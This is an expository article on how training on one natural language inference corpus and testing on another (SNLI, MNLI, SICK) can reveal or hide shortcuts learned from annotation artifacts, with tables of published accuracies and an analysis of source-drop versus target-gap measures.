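# Training on one natural language inference corpus and testing on another to detect learned shortcuts

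## The task, the two corpora and the test

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise, which is assumed to be true, and a hypothesis, and labels the relationship between them. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither holds. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". The hypothesis "The men are playing for a trophy" is neutral because it could be true or false given the premise, and "The men are asleep" is a contradiction. In older work, the task is called recognizing textual entailment.

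Researchers became interested in NLI because it seemed to be a compact test of language understanding. From 2015 on, neural networks reached high accuracy on large NLI corpora. In 2018, several groups showed that a simple classifier could achieve much of that accuracy without the premise, by using accidental patterns in how people had written the hypotheses. Researchers often check a model by training it on one corpus and testing it on another, because a rule that depends on the quirks of one corpus should fail on sentences from elsewhere. The two main corpora in this work are the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI). Their sentences are very different, but their creators obtained the hypotheses in nearly the same way, which affects what the test can detect.

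### How people wrote SNLI and MNLI

Before 2015 the main hand-labelled NLI collections had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) paid about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write hypotheses. Nearly all the premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. A worker read a caption without seeing the photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

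Each worker therefore started from a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

SNLI has 570,152 pairs: 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development (tuning and interim checks) and 10,000 for the final test. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the development and test pairs, four more workers chose a label. A label with at least three of the five votes became the official, or "gold", label. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, and standard experiments leave them out. The gold label matched the writer's intention in 91.2% of cases.

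Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, set out to fix a weakness of SNLI. Captions describe concrete scenes in short, simple sentences, so much of ordinary English hardly occurs in them. Modal verbs such as "should", for instance, turn up in fewer than 1% of SNLI's development examples and in 28% of MNLI's. For MNLI, Williams and colleagues drew premises from ten genres:

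- fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides, which supply both training and test examples
- face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, the 9/11 Commission's report, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, and short pieces on linguistics from *Verbatim*, which supply development and test examples only

The corpus has about 433,000 pairs, with 392,702 for training, 20,000 for development and 20,000 for test. The development and test sets each have a "matched" part, drawn from the five training genres, and a "mismatched" part, drawn from the other five. The mismatched part should show how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text, but at first scores on the two parts were almost the same. ESIM, a network that compares the two sentences word by word and was among the best of its time, scored 72.3% on the matched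 test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one.

MNLI's hypotheses were collected in the same way as SNLI's. For MNLI, 387 workers read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The prompts came in five versions to suit the genres, each with its own examples. Williams and colleagues write that SNLI was built "in largely the same way" and suggest that users could add it to MNLI as an unusually large captions genre. Agreement among workers was also almost identical, with all five labels matching for 58.3% of validated pairs in SNLI and 58.2% in MNLI. This similarity helps a cross-corpus test because the three labels should mean nearly the same thing in both corpora, but any habit that the instructions encourage in writers may also appear in both.

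### Habits that give the label away

People who have to write three sentences for every caption soon find quick ways to do it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for these by measuring which words appear with each label more often than chance. Negation words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are especially common in contradictions. In SNLI, so are "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Entailed hypotheses tend to use generic words, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar or "outdoors" for a beach, and vague quantities in place of exact numbers. Neutral hypotheses add details that the premise does not settle, such as describing someone as "tall" or "sad", calling something a "favorite", or giving a reason with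 "because".

Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues think the worked example in SNLI's instructions likely primed workers to adopt some of these habits. Its true caption replaces the dogs with "animals", drops their number and mentions the outdoors, and its possible caption adds a purpose, catching a stick.

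A pattern of this kind is an artifact, a surface feature of the corpus that predicts the label because of how people made the data. A shortcut is a rule a model learns that relies on an artifact instead of the relation between the sentences. A corpus can contain artifacts even if every example is labeled correctly, as when "dog" entails "animal", because artifacts come from how often a feature occurs with each label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, computed the share of each word's occurrences that fall under each label. In their count of SNLI, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. Contradictions accounted for 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping", and neutral hypotheses for 93% of the occurrences of "tall".

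Three studies in 2018 measured how well such clues predict the label, using a hypothesis-only classifier, which is trained and tested on the hypotheses without their premises. The classifiers scored far above the majority baseline, the accuracy obtained by always giving the most frequent label. They could not have done so if the label depended purely on the relation between the two sentences. The third study, *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018), used the crudest classifier and tested only SNLI of the two corpora. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the majority baseline in parentheses.

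| Study | Classifier | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText, using words and word pairs | 67.0 (34.3) | 53.9 (35.4) | 52.3 (35.2) |
| Poliak and colleagues | recurrent neural network | 69.0 (34.3) | 55.5 (35.5) | 55.2 (35.2) |
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes, using single words | 63.3 (34.3) | – | – |

Poliak and colleagues report MNLI figures for the development set because the organisers of MNLI keep the test labels private. In all three studies, a classifier given only the hypothesis labels about two thirds of SNLI correctly and somewhat more than half of MNLI. MNLI's variety of genres seems to have weakened the clues without removing them.

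The most obvious source of artifacts is that people wrote hypotheses to order, and there is decent evidence for this explanation. Tsuchiya ran the same classifier on SICK, a smaller corpus that also starts from Flickr captions but whose makers derived the sentences by hand-written rules and only then asked people for labels. The classifier scored 56.7%, exactly the majority baseline. The comparison is imperfect because SICK has only 4,500 training pairs and more than half of its labels are neutral, so a classifier has less to learn from and a higher baseline to beat. Poliak and colleagues compared ten datasets and found the largest relative gains on SNLI and MNLI, the two in which people had written hypotheses for a given label. But they also found a large gain (86.6% against 65.4%) on a dataset that other researchers had converted automatically from annotations of word roles, so artifacts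 have other sources too.

Later work also supports the suspicion. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to three language models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 86% to 96% on the machine-written sets, compared with 72% on SNLI. In the machine-written sets, one word that signalled entailment was "There", which opens the true caption in the instructions. A hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still associated "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction in SNLI's human-written hypotheses.

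The evidence so far concerns the corpora, not whether a model that receives both sentences uses the clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. On SNLI, ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy examples and 71.3% on the hard ones. On MNLI's matched set, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. A shortcut would produce this gap, but the hard examples could also be hard for other reasons.

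Tsuchiya's second experiment is more direct. He trained a recurrent network on full SNLI pairs, then tested it with every word of the premise replaced by the symbol for an unknown word. The network got 66.0% of his easy examples right and 33.7% of the hard ones, which is about chance. It had clearly learned to predict labels from hypotheses alone. The experiment cannot show how much the network relies on clues in the hypothesis when it also has a real premise.

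### Why the corpus's own test set misses a shortcut

In-distribution accuracy, the usual figure on leaderboards, is accuracy on held-out examples from the training corpus. Researchers choose these examples at random, so they follow the same distribution as the training examples. This guards against memorisation but not against shortcuts, because the artifacts that shortcuts rely on appear in both sets.

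Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the point with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they broke the link between shape and position, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would also fit any further pictures from the same source, so adding more of them could not show which rule the network had learned.

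In SNLI the equivalent of position is a word like "nobody". Bowman and colleagues kept each caption in only one of the three parts of their split, so a model cannot benefit from having seen a test caption in training. But crowd workers followed the same instructions when writing the hypotheses for all three parts, so a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "nobody" is right just as often in the test set as in training. MNLI's mismatched set also changes the subject matter, but the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues lost only 1.6 points on it, so its clues are evidently not specific to particular genres.

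The idea of testing on a different dataset came to NLI from computer vision. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) first trained a classifier to guess which of twelve image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, so the collections were recognisably different. They then trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. Average precision, a score that rewards ranking true cars above everything else, was 53.4 on the collection used for training and 27.5 on the others. Torralba and Efros suspected several causes, including the choice of pictures, photographers' habits and differences in how labellers named things. They also noted that photographers' habits might be much the same across collections, in which case testing on a different collection would not reveal them.

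### The protocol and its two measures

For NLI the test runs as follows.

1. Choose a source corpus and train the model on its training part. Measure its in-distribution accuracy on held-out source examples.
2. Freeze the model. It gets no further training, not even on a few examples from the target corpus.
3. Map the labels of the source corpus onto those of the target corpus.
4. Run the model on the target corpus's test examples and compute its accuracy.
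5. Compare that accuracy with a baseline.

The notation MNLI→SNLI means trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI.

Freezing the model matters because even a little training on the target corpus can teach it patterns specific to that corpus. Bowman and colleagues trained a recurrent network on SNLI and tested it on SICK, where it scored 46.7%, worse than always answering "neutral". After further training on SICK examples, the network reached 80.8%. The higher score is good for someone who wants a SICK model, but it no longer measures how well the rule learned from SNLI works on other data.

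SNLI and MNLI use the same three labels, so mapping between them is trivial. Other corpora have only two, entailment and not-entailment, and researchers then usually merge neutral and contradiction. This changes the baseline. On SNLI, always giving the most frequent label yields about 34% accuracy with three labels and 66% with two. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) avoids this problem by leaving out two-label corpora. It also tests on MNLI's matched development set, so "accuracy on MNLI" in such work often means accuracy on development examples.

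The choice of baseline in the last step makes more difference than one might expect. Write A(X→Y) for the accuracy of a model trained on corpus X and tested on corpus Y, with S for the source and T for the target. Then:

- source-baseline drop = A(S→S) − A(S→T)
- target-baseline gap = A(T→T) − A(S→T)

The source-baseline drop compares a model's score on the target corpus with its score on the source corpus. The target-baseline gap compares its target score with that of a model of the same kind trained on the target's own data. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) call these measures Source Drop and Target Drop in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, and explain why one is not enough. Suppose a model scores 90 on its source corpus and 75 on each of two other corpora. The drop is 15 points both times. If a model trained on the first of those corpora scores 80 there, the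 transferred model is only 5 points behind, and if a model trained on the second scores 70 there, the transferred model is 5 points ahead. Much of the drop in the first case, and all of it in the second, comes from moving to a harder corpus.

The two measures differ by exactly that change in difficulty:

drop = gap + [A(S→S) − A(T→T)]

Calderon and colleagues tested more than 14,000 such domain shifts across seven language tasks and found that a large source-baseline drop often occurred because the target was harder. Researchers still report this drop more often, partly because measuring it requires no training data from the target.

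For MNLI→SNLI, the correction goes in the opposite direction. Williams and colleagues published the necessary accuracies in 2017 to measure how difficult MNLI was, not to look for shortcuts. Besides ESIM, they trained a simple network that adds up word vectors (CBOW) and a recurrent network (BiLSTM). The accuracies are in percent, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Network | MNLI→MNLI (matched) | MNLI→SNLI | SNLI→SNLI | Source-baseline drop | Target-baseline gap |
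|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 64.8 | 51.5 | 80.6 | 13.3 | 29.1 |
| BiLSTM | 66.9 | 50.8 | 81.5 | 16.1 | 30.7 |
| ESIM | 72.3 | 60.7 | 86.7 | 11.6 | 26.0 |

ESIM trained on MNLI scores 11.6 points lower on SNLI than on MNLI, and 26 points lower on SNLI than ESIM trained on SNLI. The first figure, the drop, conceals the fact that SNLI is the easier corpus for a network trained on it, by 14.4 points in ESIM's case. The second figure, the gap, is also imperfect because the SNLI-trained network could have learned all of SNLI's give-away words, and some of its 86.7% probably comes from them. To that extent, the MNLI-trained network trails because it lacks SNLI's shortcuts, which is hardly a fault.

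## How a change of corpus exposes a shortcut or hides it

In a real corpus nobody knows all the artifacts, so it is hard to say which rule a model has learned. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) made a toy version of NLI in which they controlled both the true rule and the artifact. The premise entails the hypothesis if and only if their first letters match. They also added the letter c to every entailed hypothesis in the training set, but left it out of the test set.

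| Premise | Hypothesis in training | Hypothesis in the test | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ac | a | entailed |
| b | bc | b | entailed |
| a | b | b | not entailed |
| b | a | a | not entailed |

A standard NLI model, which encodes the two strings separately and passes the results to a classifier, fitted the training set perfectly by learning to answer "entailed" when there was a c and "not entailed" when there was none. The clean test set had no c, so the model answered "not entailed" every time and scored 50%. When Belinkov and colleagues added a strong enough penalty for encoding the hypothesis in a way that revealed the label, the same architecture scored 100% on both sets, which shows that it could learn the letter rule. Without the penalty, nothing in training favoured that rule, because looking for c worked just as well.

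The 50% also depends on the test set. The same model would have scored 100% if the entailed hypotheses there had also ended in c, and 0% if the other hypotheses had ended in c instead.

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) splits an input x into b(x), features that happen to predict the label y in the training data, and g(x), the part whose link with the label is stable, such as the meaning of the sentences. It defines the data as biased if P(y | b(x)) differs between training and test. The features may be equally common in both. A target corpus full of the word "not" will therefore expose a model that relies on "not" only if the word is no longer associated with contradiction there.

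### A simple model of the drop

Most models are less extreme than the one in the letter task. The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a model judges a share u of the items by the real relation between the sentences and is right on those with accuracy a. It judges the rest by an artifact, which gives the right label with probability p. Then:

accuracy = u·a + (1 − u)·p

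If u stays the same when the model moves to another corpus, subtracting target accuracy from source accuracy gives:

drop = (1 − u)(p_source − p_target) + u(a_source − a_target)

The first term is the loss from the artifact, and the second is the loss of real skill. If u = 0.6, a = 0.9 and p_source = 0.9, source accuracy is 0.54 + 0.36, or 90%. If real skill carries over in full, target accuracy depends only on how the artifact changes.

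| Artifact on the target | p_target | Target accuracy | Source-baseline drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.8 | 86% | 4 points |
| Absent | 1/3 | 67.3% | 22.7 points |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 58% | 32 points |

If the artifact is absent from the test corpus, a model that relies only on it is right a third of the time, because the example assumes three equally common labels. The model does worse than guessing when the artifact is reversed, since it then usually predicts a wrong label.

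A model with no shortcut (u = 1) could also score 90% on the source, then fall to 67.3% on the target because the text is unfamiliar. This 22.7-point drop is the same as the shortcut model's when the artifact is absent, so a drop alone does not prove that a model has learned a shortcut.

A small drop in accuracy does not rule out a shortcut either. In the shared case, the model loses only 4 points while judging 40% of the items by the artifact. Even that drop can disappear if the target is slightly easier, since raising a_target to 0.967 brings target accuracy back to 90%. This matters when training on MNLI and testing on SNLI, because SNLI is the easier corpus for models trained on it. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) warn in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* that a shared shortcut can even improve the score on a new dataset. In the accuracy model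 used here, that happens whenever p_target is higher than a_target.

The target-baseline gap corrects for a target that is harder for every model, but not for unfamiliar text. If a model trained on the target scores 90% there, the two models that scored 67.3% both have a gap of 22.7 points.

### What trained networks do

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) produced all three cases with a real network. They added a digit that stood for a label to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training examples. In one version, 90% of these digits matched the true label. They trained BERT on this data and tested it on MNLI examples with no digit, with the correct digit and with a wrong one. Accuracies are in percent.

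| Digits that matched the label in training | No digit (absent) | Correct digit (shared) | Wrong digit (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.6 | 97.1 | 61.7 |
| 80% | 83.7 | 95.3 | 70.4 |
| 70% | 83.9 | 92.8 | 75.5 |
| 60% | 84.1 | 90.9 | 78.5 |

The results follow the order the simple model predicts, and the differences grow with the strength of the artifact. But the scores without a digit are surprisingly high. BERT trained on ordinary MNLI scored 84.5%, and the network trained with the strongest artifact scored less than a point lower when the artifact was missing. It had learned the real task from the other 70% of its training examples, so it could still do the task without a digit. The figures in the top row imply that it would score about 86.6% on new data mixed like its training data. Its accuracy would then drop by only 3 points on clean text, although a wrong digit lowers it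 by 22 points.

The value of u is not fixed, and it also changes during training. Early on, the networks scored 100% with the correct digit and almost 0% with a wrong one, so they learned the shortcut before the task.

An artifact can be absent from a test set because the cue is missing, as in Utama and colleagues' clean test, or because the cue is present but unrelated to the label, as in an experiment by He and colleagues. They put a label word and "and" in front of every SNLI hypothesis, for example "contradiction and". In training, the word gave the true label at a chosen rate and was otherwise random. In the test it was always random. Three networks, including BERT, coped well when the rate was low. Above 60% their accuracy began to fall, and at 90% it was about 20% lower than without the cue. At 100% their accuracy fell to chance. This loss is much bigger than the one Utama and colleagues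 found on clean text, probably because a random cue misleads the network and because these networks had never seen an example without a cue. Natural artifacts can be absent in either way. For example, "not" is common in every corpus but may stop predicting the label, while "cat" is rare in government documents.

The simple model also assumes that a network uses either the relation or the artifact on a given item. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) instead analyses an idealised linear classifier that adds up all the evidence. When the real feature points to the right label, the classifier is right if the combined weight of that feature and the shortcuts that agree with the label is greater than the combined weight of the shortcuts that disagree. If the real feature has weight 3 and two shortcuts have weight 2 each, reversing one shortcut gives 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, and the answer is still right. Reversing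 both gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the answer is wrong. Accuracy on such items would therefore not drop on a target corpus that reverses only one of the shortcuts, even though the classifier uses both.

### Other reasons for a drop

The real-skill term, a_source − a_target, can be large for reasons unrelated to artifacts. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained models on SNLI, then changed the style of the test examples but kept their labels. In one version, he added slang such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the end of each hypothesis. ELECTRA-small's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.2%, and RoBERTa-large's fell from 93.1% to 89.8%. All the original words remained, including any that gave away the label. ELECTRA-small scored 89.4% on these examples when its training data included such slang.

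Replacing common nouns and verbs with emoji lowered both models' scores by about 8 points, to 80.9% for ELECTRA and 85.1% for RoBERTa. ELECTRA's vocabulary has no emoji, so the model received the symbol for an unknown word. Turning the emoji back into words raised ELECTRA's score to 88.7%. Some of the replaced words may have given away the label, which makes this a less clear example than the slang. But most of the loss probably occurred because the model could not recognize the emoji.

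Differences in difficulty matter too, even within one corpus. Calderon and colleagues trained models on each of MNLI's five training genres and tested them on the others. For fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty between genres explained on average 83% of the variation in the source-baseline drop, but only 6% of the variation in the target-baseline gap. Differences in vocabulary between genres were almost uncorrelated with the drop (a rank correlation of 0.02). Workers wrote the hypotheses for all five genres in much the same way, so the artifacts probably changed little between genres.

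Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, have a general method for dividing up a drop. They train a classifier to guess whether an input comes from the training data or the target data, and use its guesses to find inputs that are common in both. By comparing the model's errors on these shared inputs with its errors elsewhere, they split the drop into three parts:

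- the target has more of the familiar inputs that the model finds hard
- the relation between inputs and labels has changed
- the target has inputs that were rare or missing in training

For NLI, the answer depends on what counts as the input. A given pair of sentences should have the same correct label in either corpus, unless annotators follow different conventions. So if the input is the whole pair, a failed shortcut counts as trouble with hard or unfamiliar inputs, as does a failure on strange text that involves no shortcut. The method also works if the input is a single feature, such as whether the hypothesis contains "not". A failed shortcut then appears as a changed relation, but so does any other change in the sentences that contain "not".

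### Measurements that separate the causes

It also helps to measure the strength of the artifact on the target, p_target. For clues in the hypothesis, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on the source and tested on the target provides an estimate. If p_target is close to p_source, a small drop is not evidence against a shortcut. If p_target is much lower, a shortcut could explain a large drop, but one still needs to know how much the model relies on the artifact.

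To measure how often a model relies on the artifact, researchers can divide the items, much as Gururangan and colleagues did, into those where the artifact gives the right label and those where it gives the wrong one. In the simple model, accuracy is u·a + (1 − u) on the first group and u·a on the second. The difference is 1 − u, the share of items that the model judges by the artifact. With the numbers used above, the accuracies are 94% and 54%, and the difference of 40 points correctly recovers that share. This method needs only the source corpus, but it works only if the two groups are equally hard in other respects.

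An intervention avoids this condition by changing the artifact while keeping the items the same. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes such a test on MNLI. The artifact is a token that often matches the label, placed before the hypothesis. The test compares a model's accuracy on the development set when the tokens are as reliable as in training with its accuracy when they are random. Since the sentences do not change, real skill cancels out and the difference in accuracy is (1 − u)(p_source − 1/3). Debiasing is also an intervention, but it changes the training rather than the test items.

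Natural artifacts are harder to change than added tokens. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten surface patterns that a language model had proposed and that predicted labels in MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava first checked whether a model still tended to choose a pattern's usual label on examples that contained the pattern but had a different correct label. A language model then rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another checked the result. If the tested model now gave the usual label a clearly lower probability, they concluded that it relied on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, though both were trained on the same corpus. RoBERTa did not use the patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used. An artifact in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a particular model has learned the shortcut.

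The same problem comes up outside language. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) study detectors of fake speech in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They note that a change of conditions hurts almost any model, whether or not it has learned the wrong features. They added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of recordings without changing the speech. For one detector, this raised a standard measure of how serious its errors are more than fortyfold, which is strong evidence that it had relied on the pauses.

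More data from the same source cannot replace an intervention, just as more pictures of stars and moons would not have helped. Alavi explains that two different causal explanations can fit the same training data perfectly but imply that different features will stay reliable. However, interventions test only the artifacts that someone has thought of, and an edit may change the correct label without anyone noticing. For example, with the premise "Two men are playing football" and the hypothesis "The men are not playing", deleting "not" turns a contradiction into an entailment, so a model is right to change its answer. Changing the hypothesis to "The men are asleep" instead removes the negation and keeps the label.

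Edits can also make the text strange. One set of tests for NLI models adds "and false is not true" to sentences to see whether the negation misleads the models. He et al. tried these tests on a classifier whose features included negation and word overlap. It should have done very badly, but its accuracy did not fall much. They suspected that the added phrases affect models in other ways, so such a test may again partly measure how models handle unfamiliar text.

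## Six models trained and tested across SNLI, MNLI and SICK

Both corpora came with a few transfer results. Bowman and colleagues tested two networks on SICK. A recurrent network trained only on SICK scored 71.3%, 24.6 points more than their SNLI-trained network, although SICK's training set is less than a hundredth the size of SNLI's. The SNLI-trained network labelled more of SICK's neutral examples as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspected that the two projects had explained the task slightly differently to their annotators.

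Williams and colleagues also trained their simplest network, CBOW, on one MNLI genre at a time and on a random 15% of SNLI, which is about as many pairs as one genre has. On every MNLI genre, the network trained on SNLI did worse than a network trained on any single MNLI genre. In another experiment, they added a fresh 15% of SNLI to MNLI in each pass through the training data. ESIM's accuracy on SNLI rose from 60.7% to 79.7%, while its accuracy on MNLI's matched test set hardly changed (72.3% to 72.4%). The network trained only on MNLI had evidently lacked something found in SNLI's examples, which could be vocabulary, labelling conventions or give-away words.

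Neither paper reported how well a model trained on all of SNLI does on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis presented results for this at a 2019 workshop, and later work usually cites their experiment.

### The models and the pairings

They chose six models that did well on SNLI:

- BiLSTM-max, the baseline, is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions and keeps the highest value of each feature across the words. It compares the premise and the hypothesis only after turning each into a single vector.
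- HBMP, which Talman had developed with two colleagues, stacks several such networks. Each one starts from the output of the one before and reads the words again.
- ESIM is the word-by-word network that Williams and colleagues also used.
- KIM is ESIM with added information from WordNet, a database that records which words are synonyms, opposites, or broader and narrower terms.
- ESIM + ELMo gives ESIM word vectors from ELMo, a pretrained language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it.
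- BERT-base is a network of 110 million parameters, pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text and then fine-tuned on NLI. ESIM has about 4 million parameters.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained six models on SNLI, on MNLI and on the two combined (942,854 pairs). They tested the single-corpus models on SNLI, MNLI and SICK, and the combined-corpus models on SNLI and SICK. These eight pairings of training and test sets gave 48 accuracies across the six models. They used SICK, which has 9,840 labelled pairs, only for testing.

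Talman's (2019) slides on the experiment, *Neural Network models of NLI fail to capture the general notion*, show that the development data always came from a corpus used for training, so no model was tuned on the target corpus. The MNLI-trained models used MNLI's matched development set for both development and testing, so their in-distribution accuracy may be slightly too high.

The test sets are large enough that chance differences in accuracy are small. SNLI's test set has 9,824 pairs with a valid label, and MNLI's matched development set has 9,815 (Feng and Bikakis, 2026, *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*). At that size, the standard error of a single accuracy score is between 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points.

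### Accuracy on the other corpus

The table gives the results for SNLI and MNLI, in percent.

| Model | SNLI→SNLI | SNLI→MNLI | MNLI→MNLI | MNLI→SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 | 73.1 | 63.8 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 73.2 | 65.3 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 77.3 | 68.5 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 80.2 | 69.1 |
| BERT-base | 90.4 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 80.4 |

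Every model trained on SNLI or MNLI does worse on the other corpus. When trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, the BiLSTM loses 30.4 points and BERT loses 14.9. When trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, they lose 9.3 and 3.6 points. The SNLI-trained BiLSTM's 55.7% on MNLI is poor for a model that reads both sentences, since Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier, trained on MNLI, got 55.5% on the same examples.

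Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, independently found similar figures for models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. They averaged five training runs per model and tested on half of each development set. ESIM's accuracy fell from 88.3% on SNLI to 60.9% on MNLI, and BERT's fell from 90.0% to 73.5%. ESIM's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.3 points on SNLI and 12.8 points on MNLI, mostly because it was too confident, so its confidence gave little indication of how much its accuracy had dropped. BERT's error grew less, from 2.5 to 7.0 points.

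MNLI→SNLI results vary more between implementations. Williams and colleagues' ESIM scored 5.7 points lower on SNLI than the one in the table, although it had the same design and training corpus. It also scored 4.5 points lower on MNLI, so some of the SNLI difference is due to it being a weaker model.

### The average drop of 24.9 points

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report accuracy drops of 3.6 to 33.7 points, averaging 24.9. Tests on SICK account for 18 of the 30 drops behind this average, although it is often quoted as the loss in accuracy from moving from one NLI corpus to another. The accuracies on SICK, in percent, are as follows.

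| Model | SNLI→SICK | MNLI→SICK | SNLI + MNLI→SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| HBMP | 53.1 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| ESIM | 54.3 | 47.9 | 54.5 |
| KIM | 55.8 | 50.9 | 54.6 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 56.7 | 51.4 | 57.1 |
| BERT-base | 56.9 | 55.0 | 59.1 |

A model that always answered "neutral" would score about 57% on SICK, and only BERT trained on both SNLI and MNLI clearly beats that. The best model scores hardly higher than the worst, which is odd if SICK tests the same skill as SNLI and MNLI. Much of the problem is that SICK's annotators applied the labels differently.

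The 18 drops on SICK average 29.9 points. The 12 drops between SNLI and MNLI average 17.2 points, with an average of 26.0 for models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, and 8.5 for the reverse. These two figures are the relevant ones for corpora that share a definition of the task, and they differ so much that even their average is not close to either.

### Which direction is harder

Judging by these drops, training on SNLI and testing on MNLI hurts performance about three times as much as the reverse. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained every model on both corpora, so the target-baseline gap can also be computed from their table. All figures below are in percentage points.

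| Model | Drop, SNLI→MNLI | Drop, MNLI→SNLI | Gap, SNLI→MNLI | Gap, MNLI→SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 30.4 | 9.3 | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| HBMP | 30.3 | 7.9 | 16.9 | 21.3 |
| ESIM | 28.8 | 10.4 | 17.6 | 21.6 |
| KIM | 26.9 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 20.1 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 24.4 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 19.5 |
| BERT-base | 14.9 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

For all six models, the harder direction of transfer depends on the baseline. Going from SNLI to MNLI is harder when measured by the drop from a model's accuracy on its own training corpus, but going from MNLI to SNLI is harder when measured by the gap to the same model trained on the target corpus. BERT trained on MNLI loses only 3.6 points when tested on SNLI, but scores 10 points below BERT trained on SNLI.

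Two differences explain the reversal. Let D be the difference between the in-distribution accuracies, A(SNLI→SNLI) − A(MNLI→MNLI), and let C be the difference between the transfer accuracies, A(MNLI→SNLI) − A(SNLI→MNLI). Then:

- drop(SNLI→MNLI) − drop(MNLI→SNLI) = C + D
- gap(SNLI→MNLI) − gap(MNLI→SNLI) = C − D

For BERT, D is 6.4 and C is 4.9, so the drops differ by 11.3 points and the gaps by −1.5. For the BiLSTM, D is 13.0 and C is 8.1, so the drops differ by 21.1 points and the gaps by −4.9. In all six cases, C is positive but smaller than D, so the sign of the difference depends on the baseline.

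Comparing the source-baseline drops in the two directions counts the difference in difficulty between the corpora twice. Going from SNLI to MNLI moves a model to a harder corpus, which increases its drop, and going the other way reduces the drop by the same amount. If BERT scored the same number of points below a model trained on the target corpus in both directions, C would equal D, but the drops would still differ by 2 × 6.4, or 12.8 points. The actual difference is 11.3 points, so MNLI's greater difficulty accounts for all of the apparent asymmetry and slightly more.

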